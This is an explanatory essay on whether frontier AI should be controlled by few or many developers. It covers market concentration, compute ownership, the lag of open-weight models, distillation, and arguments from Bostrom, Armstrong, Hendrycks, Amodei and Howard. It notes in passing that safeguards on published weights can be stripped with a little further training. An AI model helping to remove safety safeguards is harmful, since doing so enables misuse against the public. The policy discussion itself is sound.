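# Concentrated or decentralised control of advanced AI, and the case for and against gatekeeping

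## What it means for AI to be concentrated, and how concentrated it is

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. Gatekeeping means deciding who may use, study or modify these models and on what terms. The companies make those decisions, and governments have begun to take part. Supporters of gatekeeping argue that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone at once. Opponents argue that a few gatekeepers could gain lasting power over economies, politics and the information people rely on, and that nobody could overrule them.

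The dispute becomes practical whenever a developer finishes a model that would help both defenders and attackers. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a hospital's engineers could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws and lock the hospital out of its records. The developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it to people it has checked, or keep it inside the company. Restricting it leaves out any hospital that isn't on the list, while releasing it gives the gang access on the same day as the engineers.

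### What a developer can release, and what it cannot take back

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Most of the difficulty is in training, which adjusts those numbers using an enormous amount of text and other data until the outputs are useful. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights needs only some fairly standard code and a big enough computer to run the model.

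Developers can release a model to different degrees. They may use it only internally, give access to approved people or organisations, or sell access to the public through a chat website or an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights and the model is closed, meaning that users can reach it only through the developer's service. Developers may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, with or without a licence that limits their use. The research group Epoch AI sorts the models in its database in much the same way, as unreleased, available by API, or open-weight with restricted or unrestricted use. Even open developers usually withhold something. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the account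 of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

A company that runs a closed model can later tighten a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. A company that has published a model's weights can do none of this, because the copies sit on machines it does not know about and cannot reach. Hrant Kostanyan, who favours open weights, concedes this in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Safeguards offer little help because a new owner can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A little further training is often enough to do so.

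A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. This is a reason to wait when nobody is sure what a new model can do. But many users want that permanence. A hospital that builds on downloaded weights keeps its model after a price rise or a change of policy in another country, either of which could cost it access to a rented one.

### Concentrated in which layer?

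People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated are often talking about different things. The EA Forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates the development of models, the provision of services based on them, and control over what the AI does. All three depend on a physical layer of chips and data centres.

One layer can be concentrated while another is dispersed. The Chinese company Moonshot develops the Kimi models by itself, but when it publishes a model's weights, any firm with enough hardware can sell access to that model, as the hosting company Fireworks does. Conversely, dozens of rival developers might all rent their computers from the same three cloud companies.

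It is harder to judge how concentrated control is. The essay argues that control is fairly diffuse because a great many users decide what tasks the AI performs. It concludes that the common fear of all powerful AI systems acting together as a single hostile agent is less pressing than the number of developers would suggest. Users do choose the tasks, but the company behind a closed model sets the terms. It can refuse a whole class of requests, cut off a user or replace the model overnight, and its millions of users have no vote. Fully decentralised control requires many independent actors, none of whom can veto the rest.

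The layers also share owners. Google, for example, rents computing power to the developer Anthropic while Google's own laboratory competes with Anthropic. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 public documents which of about 9,700 organisations supply chips, cloud capacity, models or money to which others. They found that companies often fill several roles at once, and they warn of circular investment, where one company invests in a second, the second in a third and the third in the first. Measuring each layer separately misses such ties. The map leaves out unannounced deals and is densest around the 36 large developers with which the search began.

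### Measuring it

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The calculation squares each firm's share of a market and adds the squares:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is firm i's share as a fraction of the whole. If shares are in percentage points, the index is the sum of their squares, without the factor of 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Since 2023, US agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Before that, the threshold was 2,500.

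Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole supply chain on this scale, with values as of July 2026. The last column below is calculated from the index by division.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
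| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Model use on the OpenRouter platform | largest firm, 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |

Concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs, and Akimitsu argues that public debate has fixed on the layer where it is lowest. The threat from these chokepoints is a loss of supply more than a rise in price. If C is the cost of a product, p the price of one input and θ that input's share of the cost, then

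∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

If an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.01% to the cost of the chip, but the chip can't be made without it. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, which is also a form of gatekeeping, several steps before anyone trains a model.

The table's low figure for models is its least reliable. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies, so it attracts people who like to switch between them. Akimitsu treats OpenRouter as a proxy, and the results are very different for other groups of users.

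Businesses are one such group. The World Economic Forum article reports that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' use of models through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models that signed the July 2026 open letter in their favour, so the origin of the number matters. It comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, where Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, reported a survey of 495 US decision-makers, carried out with an outside research firm in November 2025. Respondents said what share of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by company scale to approximate spending. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The index is then at least

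40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

and the remaining 12% could add no more than 144 even if one firm had all of it. Kostanyan reported the figure correctly. Menlo, though, is an investor in Anthropic, the company it put first. a16z, another venture capital firm, surveyed enterprises too and gave OpenAI about 56% of spending, which contributes 3,136 to the index before any rival is counted. The two firms disagree about who leads. On either set of numbers the market is well past the 1,800 line.

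Estimates for consumers in 2026 differ even more. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the firm Graphite put ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions across six chatbots at more than 81% in September 2026. That share alone puts the index for that market above 6,561 (81 squared). Three months earlier, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported a share below 50%, which would contribute less than 2,500. ChatGPT is unlikely to have gained thirty points in three months, so the two estimates probably count different things. For example, a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts as ten sessions but one user.

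*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the concentration index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The study classes the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, but it uses the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated.

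Counting by country again gives the opposite result. When Akimitsu grouped models by the nationality of their developers, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, close to the score for two equal holders. Even if a customer can choose among a dozen companies, those companies may fall under only two governments' jurisdictions.

### Who owns the computing power

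Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The market for models, by contrast, is becoming less concentrated.

A developer can use chips it doesn't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing hardware each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The estimates are about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. A related Epoch AI analysis estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of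 the world's supply and that the five developers together probably use less than half.

A good deal of computing power is therefore outside the leading laboratories. Much of it runs advertising systems and cloud services for other customers. In principle, its owners could make it available to many more developers or assign it to their own.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top US cloud companies, and Epoch AI finds that their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Chinese firms can also rent computers abroad. Despite their small share, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models from 2025 that Akimitsu counts as frontier models, while American ones released 68. Akimitsu uses the term more loosely than most. Many of the Chinese models have open weights.

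### How far open weights trail

The open–closed lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one with open weights. It is also roughly how long a gatekeeper can keep that capability restricted.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated for Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, which averaged four months. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This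 rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

Mozilla used a different method and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed-model rate, 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If both rates held, the gap would vanish in about eleven months. However, the data series is short for such a projection, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has grown from its previous figure of three months, which covered January 2023 to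 October 2025.

The lag depends on what is being tested, so two similar averages do not settle the matter. On one general index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the open model GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model of the day scored well above both. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. For hacking and cyber defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Semafor reports an estimate of four to seven months from the British government's AI institute. A joint test by the two governments' institutes, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Moonshot's July model significantly below the newest closed models. These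 cyber figures are the relevant ones for the developer with the flaw-finding model, and they suggest a lag nearer half a year than four months.

All these figures probably understate the lag between closed and open models, because they measure it from the closed model's public release. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it only internally until releasing it in April, and an open model matches it in August, the published lag is four months but the true lag is seven. If a company withholds a model altogether, as happened in 2026, no lag is recorded for it. Epoch AI's index covers only models with enough published results. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for instance, is listed in Epoch AI's database as unreleased and has no score.

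### Why the lag is short, and what could lengthen it

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling fast enough to change who can afford it. Mozilla found that the list price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The hardware needed is shrinking too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

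Those are costs of running models. Training has also become cheaper for followers. Epoch AI's database estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. It scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, and its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, but it would have to be far too high to change the conclusion.

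Better engineering could explain those savings, and so could distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, sometimes with the worked reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves it much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The follower doesn't need the stronger model's weights, only an account or thousands of accounts with the service, so a closed model can still be partly copied if the public can use it.

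Kimi K2.5's small training budget is consistent with either better engineering or distillation, so it does not show which mattered more. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, the developers of closed models could lengthen the lag considerably by policing their customers' accounts or keeping their best models off the public market. Those measures would inconvenience paying customers and have little effect on the lag if better engineering accounts for most of it.

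Companies trying to catch up with the leading AI developers are at a financial disadvantage. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla found that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Anyone may host a published model without paying its developer, so developers of open models earn little to spend on the next training run. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, the first such rise Mozilla recorded for an open model.

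Chips are the other constraint. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the 5% of computing power that Chinese companies own includes versions that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit the rules. With so little hardware, a developer can still reproduce last year's capability cheaply, but it will struggle to run the many large experiments that produce new capabilities. Tighter controls would probably lengthen the lag. They would also make distillation more attractive to the companies they restrict, which could buy answers from an American model to make up for the lack of computing power.

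## The case for keeping the most capable AI in few hands

A lag of about half a year between closed and open models is worth defending only if keeping a capability in few hands makes a catastrophe less likely. The simplest argument that it does is that fewer developers then have the chance to make a fatal mistake.

### Any one failure is enough

Suppose that n developers each build a very capable model, and that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, either by losing control of the model or by letting someone misuse it. One developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all n developers avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore

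P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% with twenty. To keep the joint risk of five developers at 10%, each would have to cut its own risk to about 2.1%.

The 10% is only an illustration. The argument depends on whether one failure anywhere would harm everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it would if the AI were superintelligent, meaning vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If they are right, a careful developer cannot protect anyone from a careless one that loses control of its AI.

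Real developers are not independent, though. They hire from the same pool of researchers and train similar systems on similar data. If they all relied on the same faulty safety method, they would fail together or not at all, and the risk would stay at 10% however many there were. If this case and full independence were equally likely, five developers would give a risk of about 25%. Dependence weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it, because adding a developer never lowers the overall risk if each developer's own risk stays the same.

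The formula also assumes that every failure is equally large. Suppose instead that a failure hurts only the developer's own customers, and that five developers each serve a fifth of the world. The expected share of people hurt is then 10%, the same as under a monopoly. But the chance that everyone is hurt falls from one in ten under a monopoly to one in 100,000 under five independent developers, because all five would have to fail at once. This calculation favours having many developers, and it suits harms such as a service outage or a widely repeated medical error. The formula is better suited to an engineered pandemic, which would spread well beyond the customers of the company whose model helped to make it.

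### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

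The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual who would. The formula above shows how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, giving it to a thousand random people carries a 0.1% risk that at least one of them would use it, and giving it to a million carries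 a 63% risk. This case for gatekeeping doesn't depend on a low opinion of the public.

Bostrom's argument also indicates how strictly access has to be limited. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would devastate civilisation if they could, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers is a change of only about a third of one order of magnitude. By the same reasoning, cutting the users of a dangerous model from 100 million to 50 million would achieve little, but cutting them to a thousand could achieve a great deal.

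One of Bostrom's partial remedies is for governments to have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. Closed AI models restrict access in much the same way. Bostrom considers such limits useful while a technology needs specialised equipment or expertise. They fail once the ingredients are widely available, and keeping the knowledge secret is at best a temporary measure because others will rediscover it. Restricted AI capabilities have tended to appear in open models within months.

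Bostrom's general solution goes much further, combining surveillance close enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction with global governance strong enough to overrule states. He concedes that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

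The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, through guns, germs, hacking and other means, yet nobody has produced a data series showing such a trend. He also worries that extreme, improbable cases make a poor basis for policy. The objection matters because the remedy has such serious drawbacks. Showing that a particular model is close to being a black ball requires evidence about actual misuse, not just a thought experiment showing that a black ball is possible.

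### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A capability can also spread when everyone who holds it means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others, and each acts only if they believe the action serves the common good. If nine developers decide that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to publish and a tenth disagrees, the tenth will publish one.

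Let V be the true value of the action and N the number of members. Each member's estimate is V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of that error. When V is negative, the chance that a given member mistakenly sees a benefit is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one member does is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16%. With four members, the chance of a mistaken release is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. This happens even though no member is biased and the average estimate may be accurate, because the highest estimate decides whether the group acts. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

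One historical example is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and like published model weights, they could not be recalled.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They can pool what they know, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept a decision made by the group. In one version of the model, a member should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least 0.54 in a group of two, or at least 1 in a group of four.

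For AI, the curse is an argument against unilateral release, but it does not favour any particular gatekeeper. In the example with V = −1, leaving the decision to one member gives a 16% chance of error. A majority vote of all five goes wrong only about 3% of the time, since at least three members would have to make the same mistake. Several independent judges deciding by majority vote therefore do better than one company deciding alone. Giving each judge a veto would also be a mistake, because if the action is good by the same margin (V = +1), the most pessimistic of five members will block it 58% of the time.

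The calculation assumes pure motives, but developers also have commercial ones. A company that sells access to a closed model has a reason to conclude that publishing models is dangerous, while a company that is behind and trying to win customers has a reason to conclude that it is safe. Developers' errors are also likely to be correlated because they read the same test results, which makes the curse milder and voting less effective.

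History also complicates the argument. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have suppressed initiative so heavily that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. If so, deciding whether to restrain a developer requires judging whether its surroundings already restrain it too much.

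### Rivalry and the incentive to cut corners

In the first calculation, p stayed fixed as developers joined. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) modelled how competition could raise p.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

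Take first a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

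At that point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
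|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams throughout the table, as supporters of concentration would expect, but it also falls when there is less enmity. In the column where teams know nothing, the risk depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving the enmity helps exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Governments that cannot or will not merge their developers could therefore try to build trust between them, for example through joint projects or agreements to share the benefits.

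Public knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse, because a leader that can see the second-place team close behind takes few precautions. This result, surprising in 2013, is now uncomfortable because developers publish benchmark scores with every release, and the same scores that reveal a small lead also help outsiders spot danger early.

Although extra teams usually increase the danger, they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

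The model provides little support for monopoly. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety and face no risk, but only because Armstrong and colleagues included no motive for cutting corners other than rivalry, and assumed that a team willing to go slowly can always achieve total safety. A real monopolist might hurry to satisfy its investors, or might trust a safety method that does not work. The model also leaves out customers and regulators who punish carelessness and so give developers a reason to compete on safety.

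### What openness does to the leader's lead

If close races are dangerous, anything that helps followers catch up has a downside. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom weighed that downside against the benefits of openness, by which he mainly meant the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

He found openness beneficial on balance in the short run, because copying software costs next to nothing and releasing it lets more people use what already exists. Its effect on progress over a somewhat longer period is less certain. A company that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and may invest less in research, but open research avoids duplicated work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

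In discussing the long run, Bostrom separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get those who hold powerful AI to use it for the common good. When everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. The leader then cannot pause without losing its lead. Suppose a method of controlling an advanced AI takes six months to build and test after the AI itself works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would have to give up first place. It also could not stay ahead with a safe version of the AI that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

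Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a leading developer that paused for six months could expect open-weight developers to overtake it. Published weights also give followers more than the source code Bostrom had in mind, because they are the product of an expensive training run. But a ban on publishing weights would not restore a comfortable lead, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another.

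The same closeness helps with the political problem because it makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom nevertheless judged the net effect on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) to be negative. One of his reasons again concerns the vulnerable world. If some future technology makes destruction much easier than defence, preventing its use will be harder in a world of many independent powers.

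Bostrom was not convinced that many AI systems would hold one another in check. Systems that different companies build from the same open code might all contain the same flaw, so their failures might not be independent. Sharing code reduces the number of separate chances for something to go wrong, but if something does, there may be no unaffected system left to help.

Bostrom did find one clear safety advantage in openness: outsiders can correct developers who fool themselves about how safe their systems are. Developers can make this mistake more easily about safety than about capability, because they get much less objective feedback on it. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, but was much more wary of openness about code when advanced AI is near. A developer could publish freely at first and close later, but if it can change its mind, its early openness does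 not assure anyone that it will share the benefits. OpenAI, which Bostrom described in 2017 as having made openness part of its brand, now keeps its best models closed.

### Denying dangerous capability to hostile actors

Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about who can obtain the most dangerous capabilities than about how many developers there are. They argue that AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would let terrorists and other rogue actors do damage that once required a state. Governments can deter other states by threatening retaliation, but they have to keep these capabilities away from groups that do not fear it. Hendrycks and colleagues take nuclear non-proliferation as their model for this.

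The plan has three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced AI chips and stopping smugglers from diverting them. Information security means protecting model weights and sensitive research from theft. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking who uses them. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model defeats information security, since anyone can download them, and largely defeats AI security, since users can remove the safeguards.

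Denying access to the most capable AI makes sense if attackers gain more than defenders when both have it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is true in some fields, including biology. Where defenders gain more, denying access would make the world less safe, so the argument depends on the evidence about each kind of misuse.

The case for restricting the most capable AI can be made without giving one company or country sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly project and call their own strategy multipolar. They expect a bid for sole possession of superintelligence to provoke an attack. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning: great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, so they would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks, or even strike the data centres and power supplies it depended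 on. On this view, a few rival powers should hold the most capable AI and jointly keep it from everyone else. This would concentrate control much more than free release would, but the remaining competitors might still race.

Anthropic's position in 2026 shows how a leading developer of closed models applies these arguments to policy. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed the open letter against restrictions, and Google and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

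In a statement Anthropic published in late July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which he called a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights. He also fears that models will be misused in cyber and biological attacks, or will not reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open weights may make these latter risks greater, because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

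He asked for three things instead:

- The United States and its companies should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and the government should crack down on smuggling.
- The government should act against industrial-scale distillation, which in his view can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

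The testing proposal is the closest of the three to gatekeeping. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again, but this might not work for an open model, because users could remove the filters. A test that took this into account would prevent the publication of some open models without banning them all.

Amodei's objection to a ban, that it restrains only those who obey it, also applies to his own proposals. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to agree to it. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China would suffer from them too. Chip controls depend less on the targeted developer's goodwill because they bind its suppliers, though smuggling weakens them.

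The measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because chip controls and action on distillation would both slow the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with its own. Testing, however, would apply to Anthropic's models too. The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with no stake in the outcome.

Amodei's worry about biology shows the limits of a short delay. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. If an open model matches a restricted one after six months, software companies may have had time to fix many of the flaws it can find, but six months is far too short to prepare for a new pandemic. Gatekeepers would therefore have to keep the biological capability out of open models for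 years, which requires the cooperation of every developer able to build such a model.

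## The case that many independent developers are safer

Supporters of decentralised control see a new developer as a backup. If one company's system fails, or its managers misjudge a risk, other systems still work, and people outside the company can spot the mistake and limit the damage. OpenAI began with this argument, though it now keeps its best models closed. But if one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, every new developer adds to the danger.

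### OpenAI's founding rationale

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website leaves out the word "safely".

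OpenAI's founders feared that one company would develop advanced AI alone. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few, in an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*. According to Greenspun (2023) in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, the founders thought many independent, competing AI systems could stop a bad one, just as people work together to stop wrongdoers.

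Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its leaders were planning to make it less open. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk and others that this would make sense as the company got closer to building AI. He worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. In the email, quoted by UPI (2024), he explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, not that OpenAI had to share its science. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI's 2024 account.

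Money became a second reason. OpenAI later wrote that by early 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars for computing power. The email came before that, so cost was not the only motive. But OpenAI released the email during a legal dispute with Musk, when it had an interest in showing that he had agreed to the change.

### Regulating use instead of development

Jeremy Howard, founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote about OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the weights of its language model GPT-2. By 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-4 only as a service, and a white paper with many authors connected to OpenAI and Google proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of frontier models. That year, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard argued that such rules could make a catastrophe more likely.

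Howard argues that a large model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow, filtered service. People with the full model can retrain it, study its internals and use it without filters. He expects their advantage to grow, because they can also use it to build better models.

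If access to full models is restricted, everyone who wants money or power will want one. Some will train their own, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million. Others will steal a copy or bribe an employee for one. The restriction would leave the most powerful technology with large companies, governments and criminals, and everyone else without the means to defend themselves.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments would also protect the infrastructure directly. If a desktop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers.

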